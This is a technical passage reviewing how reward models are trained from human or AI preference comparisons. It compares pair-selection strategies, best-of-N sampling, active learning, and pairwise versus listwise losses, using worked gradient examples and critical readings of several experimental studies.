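They also tested practical pairs on UltraFeedback prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing the answers and a strong scoring model as the oracle. Training on 2,048 best-vs-random or best-vs-worst pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Larger N again helped most when data were scarce, but smaller N never did better. Best-vs-worst pairs beat best-vs-random pairs when data were scarce and did about as well otherwise.

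They recommend a larger N when training is limited by the number of labels. When labels are cheap, they recommend a smaller N and using the saved computation for more pairs. This advice counts picking the best of N as one label, however large N is. They justify that assumption by saying that a knockout tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds, and the tournament needs N − 1 comparisons.

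Counting those comparisons changes how to interpret the UltraFeedback result. The 2,048 pairs with N = 16 required 32,768 answers and 30,720 comparisons, while the 8,192 pairs with N = 2 required 16,384 answers and 8,192 comparisons. A larger N still makes sense for images, which people can scan quickly, or when an existing model makes the selections. When people have to read long answers, N = 2 may well take less work.

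A developer can also widen the margins between particular answers by changing the distribution the answers are sampled from. In the independent variant, each additional sample adds about log(F(A)/F(B)) to the margin between A and B, which is 0.22 for the top two of the five answers and 0.69 for the bottom two. The margin grows faster when more of the base distribution lies between the two answers in quality. Pukdee and colleagues call this portion of the distribution the between mass.

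For safety, the recommended source writes many mediocre answers that are flawed but not obviously dangerous, because these fall between harmful and acceptable answers. For reasoning, the recommended source can write decent solutions but often makes small mistakes. General assistants need answers spread across the middle and upper range of quality.

Their tests of this advice used 512 pairs per dataset with N = 4, and varied how common answers in a chosen band of scores were. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, extra low-scoring answers helped most and extra high-scoring ones did substantial harm. On grade-school mathematics, making middling answers rarer improved accuracy. This is consistent with the advice because the generator's middling answers scored high relative to the answers in the test. The generator's answers clustered around 25, about the same as the test's correct answers, while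 the test's incorrect answers averaged around 15.

Pukdee and colleagues used the oracle's own scores to reshape the distribution. A developer would need an earlier evaluator for this step, and that evaluator's mistakes would affect the new data.

### Close pairs or wide pairs

Whether to compare closely matched answers or answers far apart in quality depends on the labeller. If the labeller is noisy and follows the Bradley-Terry model, closely matched pairs have the most Fisher information, because their win rates change most with the score difference. An oracle always picks the better answer, however small the difference, so its labels show only the order. Pairs that are far apart are then better, because the model can misjudge both scores considerably and still rank them correctly. Best-of-N sampling, which assumes an oracle, deliberately produces such pairs.

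Even with a noisy labeller, the best pairs to compare depend on the developer's aim. A developer who needs accurate margins is better off comparing answers that are close in quality, while one who mainly needs to rank clearly different answers correctly can use pairs that are further apart. For a majority vote to pick the better answer at least 95% of the time, 3 labels are enough if labellers prefer that answer 90% of the time, but about 65 are needed if they prefer it 60% of the time. Most human labellers make few mistakes when the quality gap is wide and many when it is narrow, so moderate gaps are a sensible default.

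Comparing only items that are far apart in the ranking is not enough to rank them all. If an oracle compares items that share nothing a model could generalise from, its answers on other pairs don't determine the order of two neighbours, so each neighbouring pair needs its own comparison. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers is more efficient than choosing pairs at random. *Just Sort It!* (2015) points out that recovering a ranking of n items from random pairs takes on the order of n² comparisons, while a sorting algorithm needs about n log n. For 64 items, there are 2,016 possible pairs, and n log₂ n is 384.

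### Active selection

Active learning chooses comparisons based on what the model has already learned. The simplest rule picks pairs whose predicted result is closest to 50–50, but this can fill a batch with nearly identical pairs. D-optimal selection avoids this by choosing the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The determinant is large only if the pairs jointly cover many directions in feature space, so a second pair that repeats the first adds little.

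Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on three language models and two datasets, again with a scoring model supplying the labels. D-optimal selection and a version of it that also counts earlier labels performed best and varied least between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped further.

Another rule is to ask about pairs whose order is still undecided. Suppose the model estimates one margin as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the order of that pair is settled. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) subtracts the absolute value of the estimated margin from the half-width of its interval and queries the pair with the largest result. The result is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it chooses the second.

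In an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a margin of ε and the rest have a margin of 1, their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. A rule that looks only at the width of the interval needs d/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels versus 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The weakness of their rule is that it uses labels on near ties, whose order hardly matters for many purposes. At a margin of 0.1, the better answer wins only 52.5% of the time.

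A model may also be unsure either because the answers are equally good or because it has not yet learned how to compare them. More labels help only in the second case. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to separate the two, by selecting the query whose label is expected to reveal the most about the model's parameters. This favours pairs on which plausible versions of the model confidently disagree. Developers can choose the labeller in a similar way, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) covers methods that send each query to the person whose expertise should help most.

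*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest practical comparison. Thirty open models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, a selection rule picked two answers, and a large language model rated them to decide the winner. The researchers trained a scoring model on the resulting pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also trained a policy on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate scoring model. The table gives the gains over the starting model, with the policy's gain averaged over four tests.

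| Selection rule | Answers to judge per prompt | Scoring model's gain | Policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | 0.287 | 0.036 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| Most uncertain result | 2 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers likely to be strong | 2 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Fixed large model and small model | 0 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

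Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for scoring models and 0.008 for policies as noise. By that standard, neither best-of-four pairs nor the most uncertain pairs produced a better scoring model than random pairs. The best rule was to choose the pair with the largest plausible gap, given the current estimates. Pairs of two strong answers were worse than random pairs, so a method for finding good answers can be a poor way to collect training data.

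The last row shows that wide gaps alone don't produce a good scoring model. Always pairing the same large model with the same small one gave the best policy but by far the worst scoring model, probably because the answers were too uniform. Random pairs, which are varied, produced a scoring model fairly close to the best one.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection when DPO trains a policy on fresh samples of its own answers. The paper tested only one strategy, choosing uncertain prompts and then filtering pairs by margin, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The source of the answers may explain much of the difference from Melikidze and colleagues' results. Their answers came from thirty models of very different ability, which produce more wide gaps in quality than samples from one policy do. Before building a selection system, a developer can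 score a few hundred candidate sets with an existing evaluator to see how much the answers differ.

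## Choosing the loss: how each one moves the scores

Depending on the loss, the same ranking of four answers can push an evaluator's scores in different directions. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each score, and a training step moves each score in proportion to its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. In a real network the scores depend on shared weights and cannot move independently, so the gradient shows only the changes each loss pushes for, but that is enough to compare the losses.

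### The formulas

If the labeller prefers an answer with score $s_w$ to one with score $s_l$, the pairwise logistic loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

A training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$, which is the probability the model gave to the loser winning. A pair in the wrong order with a margin of −1 moves each score by 0.73, while a pair in the right order with a margin of 5 moves each by only 0.007. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a scoring model for robot tasks, cites this as an advantage of the loss because training concentrates on pairs that are ambiguous or in the wrong order.

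The listwise loss known as ListMLE is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the labeller's order:

$$L_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left[ \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{(j)}} - s_{(k)} \right]$$

Each term is one choice of the best answer from those that remain. The top-choice loss keeps only the first term:

$$L_{\text{top}} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j} - s_{\text{best}}$$

Machine-learning researchers also call this loss InfoNCE, and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) points out that it is the Plackett-Luce loss without the sum over ranking positions.

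ListNet works with graded ratings $y$ instead of an order. It converts both ratings and scores into probabilities of coming first, and measures the mismatch between them:

$$L_{\text{ListNet}} = -\sum_i \phi_i \log \rho_i, \qquad \phi_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The $\phi_i$ are soft targets because every answer gets a share of the probability. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2021) derives the gradient for losses of this form. A gradient step changes each score by $\phi_i - \rho_i$, the target probability minus the predicted one. The same rule applies to the top-choice loss, where the target is 1 for the best answer and 0 for the rest, and to each term of the Plackett-Luce loss.

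LambdaRank starts from a gradient instead of a loss. For a pair in which answer $i$ has a higher rating than answer $j$, it raises $s_i$ and lowers $s_j$ by

$$\lambda_{ij} = |\Delta\text{NDCG}_{ij}| \; \sigma(s_j - s_i)$$

The first factor is how much NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality, would change if the two answers swapped places in the current ranking. The second is the ordinary pairwise step. NDCG adds up $(2^{y_i} - 1)/\log_2(1 + \text{rank}_i)$ over the list and divides by the total for the ideal order, so mistakes near the top lower the score more. LambdaMART, a ranker built from decision trees, uses the same weighting. Bruch called it the state of the art in 2021, even though the loss behind its gradient was still unknown.

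### One step on four answers

Suppose an evaluator early in training gives answer A a score of 1, B a score of 2, and C and D scores of 0. The correct order is A, B, C, D, so the evaluator has wrongly put B first and cannot yet tell C from D. The probabilities it predicts for A, B, C and D coming first are 0.22, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.08.

The top-choice loss has a target of 1 for A, so it raises A's score by 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 and lowers the other three scores by their responses' predicted probabilities.

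The Plackett-Luce loss produces the same score changes and adds those from two more choices. When B competes with C and D, its predicted probability of being chosen is 0.79, so B's score rises by 0.21 while C's and D's each fall by 0.11. When only C and D remain, each has a probability of 0.5, so C's score rises by 0.5 and D's falls by 0.5.

With all six pairs, the moves are 0.73 for A over B, 0.27 each for A over C and A over D, 0.12 each for B over C and B over D, and 0.5 for C over D. The table gives the totals. The ListNet and LambdaRank figures are based on assumed labeller ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the answers.

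| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, A over D | +0.27 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| All six pairs, summed | +1.27 | −0.49 | +0.11 | −0.89 |
| Top choice | +0.78 | −0.61 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.78 | −0.40 | +0.31 | −0.69 |
| ListNet | +0.42 | −0.37 | +0.005 | −0.05 |
| LambdaRank | +0.18 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

The evaluator's mistake is scoring B above A. The single-pair loss narrows that gap by raising A and leaves B unchanged. All the other losses raise A and lower B, but their effects on C and D differ widely.

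Top-choice training on this label never separates C from D, because they start level and receive identical moves. If C had started at 1 and D at 0, the loss would have lowered C by 0.20 and D by 0.07, narrowing a correct gap. Only other labels can separate them. A noisy labeller might sometimes name C as the best and, less often, D, or the features that make C better than D might also mark the winners for other prompts.

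In the Plackett-Luce row, by contrast, the choice between C and D moves both of their scores more than any other choice does. Zhu and Klabjan (2020), in *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings*, consider this a weakness because the loss treats every position as equally important, while search users care mostly about the top. LambdaRank gives the pair C–D only about a twentieth of the weight it gives A–B, which is reasonable for search results but not for an evaluator that has to tell a bad answer from a dangerous one.

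The overall size of the moves in a row matters little, since the developer can change the step size. How that size grows with the number of answers matters more. If the evaluator has scored eight answers in exactly the reverse order, with very wide gaps, the moves add up, ignoring sign, to 2 for the top-choice loss, 14 for Plackett-Luce and 32 for all pairs summed. Averaging the pairs from each prompt, as the InstructGPT team did, keeps the larger sets from dominating training.

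In this example, Plackett-Luce raises each of the seven better answers by 1 and lowers the worst by 7, because the overrated worst answer is the main competitor in every choice. The pairwise loss instead spreads the correction in even steps, from +7 for the best answer to −7 for the worst.

### Ratings as targets

ListNet's loss can be lower for a wrong order than for a correct one. In Zhu and Klabjan's example, two answers have ratings of 2 and 1. Scores of 20 and 1 put them in the right order but give a loss of about 5.1, while scores of 1 and 2 put them in the wrong order and give a loss of about 1.0.

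The ratings give target probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With scores of 20 and 1, the model gives the second answer almost no chance of coming first, and the loss is 0.27 × 19, or 5.1. ListNet's loss is lowest when the margin equals the rating difference, here 1, and rises on either side. Any margin above about 3.8 in the correct order gives a higher loss than the wrongly ordered scores.

ListNet is therefore closer to a regression on rating differences than to a pure ranking loss. This is useful if the sizes of the differences are meaningful, for example when a panel has agreed on what separates a 3 from a 4. If the labeller only meant to rank the outputs, the loss still fits the sizes of the gaps between ratings, which the labeller didn't intend to convey anything.

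Bruch made ListNet's targets proportional to $2^{y_i} - \gamma_i$, where each $\gamma_i$ is between 0 and 1. He proved that the new loss bounds a transformed version of NDCG, a guarantee that ListNet and LambdaMART lack. The problem in the example remains. With $\gamma_i = 0$, the targets are 0.67 and 0.33, and the loss is 6.3 for the correctly ordered scores and 1.0 for the wrongly ordered ones. A bound of this kind guarantees a good ranking when the loss is low, but a good ranking can still have a high loss.

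Ties are a problem for ListMLE, which needs a complete order. If a labeller picks only the best two and the worst two of eight answers, 96 different orders fit that label. Training on one of them at random would teach the model distinctions that the labeller never made.

Zhu and Klabjan's solution is to compare each answer only with those in lower tiers:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{lower tiers}} e^{s_j}}$$

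In the example, each of the two best answers is scored against the six below it, and each of the four middle ones is scored against the two worst. This gives six terms, none of which depends on the order within a tier. The full loss also gives higher tiers more weight, but a developer who cares about weak answers can leave out this weighting.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Each row of the table sums to zero, apart from rounding. As with the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so none of these losses can raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together.

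Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves even a listwise loss unchanged, because in the softmax the constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Listwise training therefore does not teach a model an absolute scale. As Sargood and colleagues note, rankings under the Plackett-Luce model fix the reward only up to an additive constant. Ranking fifty answers to a prompt instead of two gives fifty scores that are consistent with one another, but it does not show whether any of the answers is acceptable.

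Changing the formula can change the kind of constant left undetermined, but it doesn't remove the constant. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the model's output as an answer's worth instead of the logarithm of its worth. Doubling every worth then leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the undetermined constant is a multiplier.

The overall level of a trained network's scores for each prompt comes from the starting weights, any penalty on large weights, and whatever the network carries over from other prompts. A rule such as "accept any answer that scores above zero" would depend on these incidental factors. A developer who needs such a threshold has to collect other labels, such as ratings of whether each answer is acceptable. Comparisons between answers to different prompts also help because they connect the prompts' levels, but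 the same constant can still be added to every score in the dataset without changing the loss. Zhu and colleagues remark that their theory extends to such comparisons.

The size of the margins can be just as arbitrary. If labellers choose A over B 80% of the time, the pairwise loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so the margin reflects how often they disagree. If A always wins, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. When the two scores can move freely under gradient descent with a step size of 1, the margin after t steps is roughly the natural logarithm of 2t, or 7.6 after a thousand steps and 14.5 after a million. It then reflects the length of training more than the quality of the answers. The Plackett-Luce and top-choice losses behave the same way when the labels never vary.

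*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a paper on training image generators, avoids runaway margins by using numerical rewards for a whole set of images. Its listwise loss gives each image a finite best score, based on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other images in the set. As with ListNet, the quality of the resulting gaps between scores depends on the quality of the numbers used to set them.

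*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether comparisons define a meaningful numerical reward beyond the order of the outputs. It proposes judging a scoring model by its errors in pairwise win rates, which do not depend on the scale of the scores. It also notes that the data needed to fit a Bradley-Terry model can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

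The reason is visible in Zhu and colleagues' error bounds, which contain the factor

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{m} + e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the widest margin the model can express. This equals p(1 − p), the Fisher information in the most lopsided possible comparison. It is 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. The number of comparisons in their guarantee grows with $1/\gamma^2$, so allowing the wider margin multiplies it by about 21,000. That is a worst case, and real data need not be so demanding, but it is a good reason to limit the range of the scores.

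### Numerical ratings: fit the values or the differences

When every answer has a number, such as a human rating or the result of an automatic check, developers can fit the numbers directly with a pointwise loss or fit only the differences between them, which discards some information. *Rewarding DINO* had numerical rewards but trained on pairs, partly because this let each task have its own reward scale.

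Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when this helps. They assume that the average rating of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)$$

The first part depends on the answer, and the model can learn it. The second is a nuisance term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. It could come from an easy prompt on which all answers get high marks, or from a generous rater, and it may be too complicated for the model to fit.

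The pointwise method minimises the squared error of each predicted rating. The pairwise method minimises the squared error of each predicted rating difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the nuisance term cancels. (This is not the logistic loss, which uses only the winner.)

The nuisance term can make the pointwise method prefer worse answers. Suppose, for example, that the model sees only the length of an answer. One prompt has answers of lengths 1 and 2, with ratings of 5 and 4. Another has answers of lengths 3 and 4, with ratings of 9 and 8. For both prompts, the longer answer is worse by one point. But a straight line fitted to all four ratings has a slope of +1.4, because the prompt with longer answers has higher ratings overall. The pointwise model would therefore choose the worse answer for both prompts. Fitting the differences within each prompt gives the correct slope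 of −1.

Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for a model that chooses from a finite number of functions. There are $n$ prompts with $K$ answers each. Leaving out constants, the bounds are

$$\text{pointwise:} \quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{n} + \frac{v}{nK}\right) \log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

$$\text{pairwise:} \quad \left(\frac{F^2}{n} + \frac{v + FR}{nK}\right) \log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

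$F$ is the largest absolute score any of the functions can give, $R$ is the limit on the ratings, $v$ is the variance of the rating noise, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions. Each bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The error is the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average, because only differences within a prompt affect the choice of answer.

The important term is $\varepsilon$, the squared error of the best available function in predicting the ratings themselves. It includes the nuisance term and does not shrink with more data. The pairwise bound has no such term. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the pointwise method keeps choosing worse answers no matter how many prompts it has, while the pairwise method's chance of making any mistake falls exponentially with the number of prompts.

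The pairwise method has a further advantage when $R$ is much larger than $F$, which happens when ratings vary widely between prompts. The term $FR$ is then divided by the total number of answers instead of the number of prompts. However, ignoring constants can make this advantage look larger than it is. With 1,000 prompts, eight answers each, $F = 1$, $R = 10$ and $v = 1$, the pairwise bound is about a fifth of the pointwise one if we ignore constants and $\varepsilon$, but about three quarters of it with the theorem's actual constants.

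For linear models, which multiply fixed features by learned weights, neither method is always better. The pairwise method still removes the nuisance term, but differences can contain less information about the weights. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with feature values of 1 and 2, and the second appears 1% of the time. Every rating helps to estimate the weight on this feature, but only about 2% of pairs contain both answers, and the rest show no difference. The pointwise method is better here if there is no nuisance term.

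The reverse happens when a feature rarely appears and is the same for all answers to a prompt. The pointwise method has to estimate the feature's weight from a few prompts, while the pairwise method doesn't need the weight because the feature cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt, where answers that differed in true value rarely appeared together. With no nuisance term, the pointwise method chose better answers in every run where true values varied. As the nuisance term grew, the pairwise method began to choose better answers than the pointwise method.

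They then tested both methods on real text. A small Llama model wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing scoring models rated them. Linear models trained on 800 of the prompts then chose answers to the other 200. With at least 64 rated answers per training prompt, the gap in reward between the chosen answer and the best available one was significantly smaller for the pairwise method than for the pointwise method. With 512, this gap was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% smaller for the three scoring models.

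People rarely rate 64 answers to one prompt, so these results apply mainly to AI labellers and automatic checks. The ratings may also favour the pairwise method. They came from scoring models, which can shift all the ratings for a prompt by an arbitrary amount, and taking differences between ratings removes that shift. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss, which most scoring models use.

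### Fitting a ranking whole or as pairs

A developer with full rankings can fit them jointly with the Plackett-Luce loss or split them into pairs. Joint fitting maximises the likelihood of the full ranking, while splitting multiplies the pair probabilities as though the pairs were independent. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge to the right weights as the data grow, provided that the true reward is linear in known features and the labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model. They also showed that joint fitting is more efficient with enough data.

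Zhu and colleagues' bounds for limited data appear to favor the split method instead, because the bound on the joint method's error contains a factor of K² that the split method's bound lacks. They attribute this to a loose analysis, and their simulation supports that explanation. With three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the joint method had the smaller error as the data grew, and the difference was clearer for K = 9 than for K = 4.

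The size of the advantage is easy to calculate when all K answers are equally good and each has its own free score. The variance of the estimated scores is then proportional to

$$\text{joint:} \quad \frac{K-1}{K - H_K} \qquad\qquad \text{split:} \quad \frac{4(K+1)}{3K}$$

where $H_K = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}$. For K = 2 the two are equal, as they should be. For K = 4 the joint method needs 6% fewer rankings for the same precision, and for K = 9 about 12% fewer. The saving never exceeds 25%, however long the rankings are. Answers of unequal quality would give different figures, but in this case the choice between joint and split fitting matters much less than the choice between a full order and a top choice.

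The two methods treat the top and bottom of a ranking differently. If four answers have equal scores, the pairwise loss moves them in even steps of +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, from first place to last. Plackett-Luce moves them by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so it pushes the last answer down harder than it pushes the first one up. This suits the lopsided Gumbel errors that the model assumes, which make a poor answer look excellent more often than they make a good answer look terrible. A labeller's real errors may be symmetric, in which case even steps may be better and joint fitting could lose its advantage.

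Splitting rankings into pairs is a clearer problem when a developer wants to know how certain the scores are. In the same equal-quality case, treating the pairs as independent understates the variance by a factor of (K + 1)/3. For rankings of eight answers, the true variance is three times the estimated one.

Later work has not settled which method is better. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency if the learner selects informative sets, a gain that earlier analyses had not shown. They also found that splitting the rankings into pairs was faster to compute and worked better in practice than the Plackett-Luce method. Katkuri and colleagues' own robot experiments found no significant difference between the two methods after correcting for multiple tests.

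### Near-certain preferences

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models both infer the result of an unseen comparison from other comparisons. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that when some preferences are almost certain, small errors in their probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred result.

Consider two good answers, X and Y, that labellers have compared only with a terrible answer, Z. X beats Z 99% of the time and Y beats Z 98% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model the margins add up, so

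$$s_X - s_Y = (s_X - s_Z) - (s_Y - s_Z) = 4.60 - 3.89 = 0.70$$

and X should beat Y 67% of the time. Now suppose that two training runs learn slightly different values for the first comparison, while both learn the second correctly. If a run learns 99.99% instead of 99%, it predicts that X beats Y 99.5% of the time. If it learns 98.01%, it predicts 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli, who use these numbers, print 96% for the first prediction, but their formula gives 99.5%.) An error of about one percentage point therefore decides whether the evaluator sees the two answers as equal or one as far better.

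This happens because the sigmoid flattens at its ends. Margins of 3.9 and 9.2 produce nearly the same win rate against Z, so the labels hardly distinguish between them. Estimating the margin between X and Z with a typical error of 0.5 would take about 400 comparisons, while an evenly matched pair would take 16, and most answers in a scoring model's training data appear in only one comparison.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that replacing the sigmoid with another smooth curve does not solve the problem. As long as the win rate depends only on the margin and rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the margin grows, the predicted preference can be arbitrarily sensitive to a known preference that is close enough to certain. They calculate that in the Bradley-Terry model, if all values of the two known win rates were equally likely, the prediction would change more than twice as fast as the first win rate in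 about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. Lopsided comparisons are far more common than under this assumption in data that pair the best answer with the worst, so evaluators trained on such data are probably more prone to this sensitivity.

Xu and Kankanhalli find the same sensitivity in the Plackett-Luce model. The result that Katkuri and colleagues describe as proving this model strictly more robust than Bradley-Terry concerns the probabilities of whole orders. For two answers, the Plackett-Luce prediction is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the same scores, so it is equally sensitive to errors in them. Rankings can still help because a labeller who ranks X, Y and Z compares X with Y directly. The evaluator then doesn't have to infer the margin between X and Y from two near-certain results, whether the developer fits the ranking whole or as pairs.

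## What experiments comparing the losses found

Few published experiments isolate the effect of the loss, which requires training the same model on the same answers and labels and tuning both runs with equal care. Usually the labels, the input or the tuning differed too, and some of the reported advantages of one loss over the other are no larger than the effect of an unrelated design choice.

### Regression and score compression

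Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains for a listwise loss in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*. They trained small language models to score explanations of simple inferences, such as why a man playing guitar on stage implies that a musician is performing. Each inference comes with five explanations in descending tiers: gold, good, fair, poor and nonsense.

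The table gives two measures for RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters. Rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is random. The separation ratio is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the true scores. The last column shows how many steps policy training took to converge with each kind of score.

| Loss | Rank correlation | Separation ratio | Policy training steps |
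|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (pointwise) | 0.51 | 0.09 | never converged |
| Binary (Bradley-Terry) | 0.55 | 0.12 | 3,200 |
| RankNet (all pairs) | 0.68 | 0.34 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG (a smooth version of NDCG) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1,400 |
| ListNet | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1,000 |

Bailleux and colleagues call the problem with regression "score compression". In the guitar example, the regression model gave the gold explanation 0.51 and a sentence about penguin migration 0.48. The rest fell in between, so the range was only 0.03. ListNet's scores ran from 0.91 to 0.13, a range of 0.78. The policies were small GPT-2 models trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the expected reward. If rewards differ by only 0.01, noise can hide the difference.

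With ListNet's scores, the policy's explanations averaged 4.1 out of 5 for quality, and 9% contained errors. With the binary loss, they averaged 3.2, and 18% contained errors. Regression gave 2.9 and 34%, slightly worse than a generator trained without any scoring model (3.1 and 28%).

However, squared error does not compress scores by itself. The true scores average about 0.85 for gold explanations and 0.15 for nonsense, so a regression model that recognised the tiers would score the two about 0.7 apart. ListNet's loss is lowest at roughly the same gaps, since it fits rating differences. When a regression fits as well as it can, its separation ratio equals the correlation between its predictions and the true values. Here the ratio was 0.09 and the rank correlation was 0.51, so spreading the predictions almost sixfold would have lowered the squared error. The regression run seems to have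 ended far from the minimum of its loss, and better tuning might have removed most of the compression.

The pairwise results look odd too. RankNet's scores had a range of 0.43, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a margin that size means the better answer wins only 61% of the time. In the training labels, a gold explanation always beats a nonsense one, so a well-fitted pairwise model should have a much wider margin, unless someone rescaled the scores afterwards. The binary loss and RankNet use the same formula, so the gap between 0.55 and 0.68 must come from which pairs each used or from how the training went.

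Compression is also easy to undo, since multiplying every score by 20 widens the range without changing the order. The scale matters in these runs because PPO applied a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, which can outweigh very small rewards. Bailleux and colleagues report no run with rescaled scores, so their policy results do not show how much of ListNet's benefit came from its wider range and how much from its better ordering.

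Some of the figures conflict. An appendix table gives ListNet a rank correlation of 0.75 on RoBERTa-base, not 0.92. The regression, RankNet and ApproxNDCG results for RoBERTa-base are identical to those for another model, DeBERTa-v3, on which ListNet reached 0.80. It is therefore safer to say that ListNet led RankNet by 0.80 to 0.68 than by 0.92 to 0.68. The appendix also lists the policy runs as 3,000 steps long, fewer than the binary loss supposedly needed to converge.

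The biggest limitation is the data. People wrote the gold explanations, but fixed templates produced the other four tiers. The poor explanations name the wrong label, and the nonsense ones are about things like penguins and purple elephants. A model can sort these explanations by their wording without judging whether they are sound, which is rarely possible with real answers. All four of the larger models tested, with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, sorted them perfectly.

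Bailleux and colleagues write in their abstract that pairwise losses handle noisy natural labels better, which would limit ListNet's advantage to clean data. Their results don't show this, since ListNet beat RankNet by 0.12 to 0.13 on all four datasets. The claim may still be right, because answers made from templates are weak evidence for or against a claim about natural labels.

### Ratings, preferences and their strength

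Regression did much better in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia study designed to compare it fairly with Bradley-Terry training. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). Both methods could therefore be trained on the same prompts and answers, each with labels collected for that method.

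The researchers tested two ways of using the strength of a preference. The margin version subtracts the strength from the score difference before applying the sigmoid, so a stronger preference requires a wider gap to reach the same loss. The weighted version multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength. Suppose A is much better than B, with a strength of 3, and the model scores A 1 point higher. The margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores B 3 points higher, the margin loss is 6.0 and the weighted loss is 9.1.

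All the models started from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. In the last column, Bradley-Terry training started from the finished regression model.

| Loss | Trained alone | Trained after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
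| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry hardly matters as long as the loss uses all the information in the label. Plain Bradley-Terry ignores the strength of the preference, and weighting the loss by that strength raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Training with regression and then weighted Bradley-Terry worked best, and then extrapolating the change in the model's parameters raised accuracy to 94.1. The reverse order reached only 92.2, probably because Bradley-Terry scores fall far outside the 0-to-4 range that regression then has to fit.

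Differences of a few tenths mean little because the researchers saved several checkpoints for each method and reported the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to compare them. The data were also not perfectly matched, because filtering removed about a third of the preference labels, mostly where annotators disagreed or had no clear overall favourite.

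Still, a well-tuned regression model was as good as the best Bradley-Terry model trained alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regression necessarily compresses scores. Regression scores are easier to interpret, because a 4 means a perfectly helpful answer for any prompt. By contrast, the best combined model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one.

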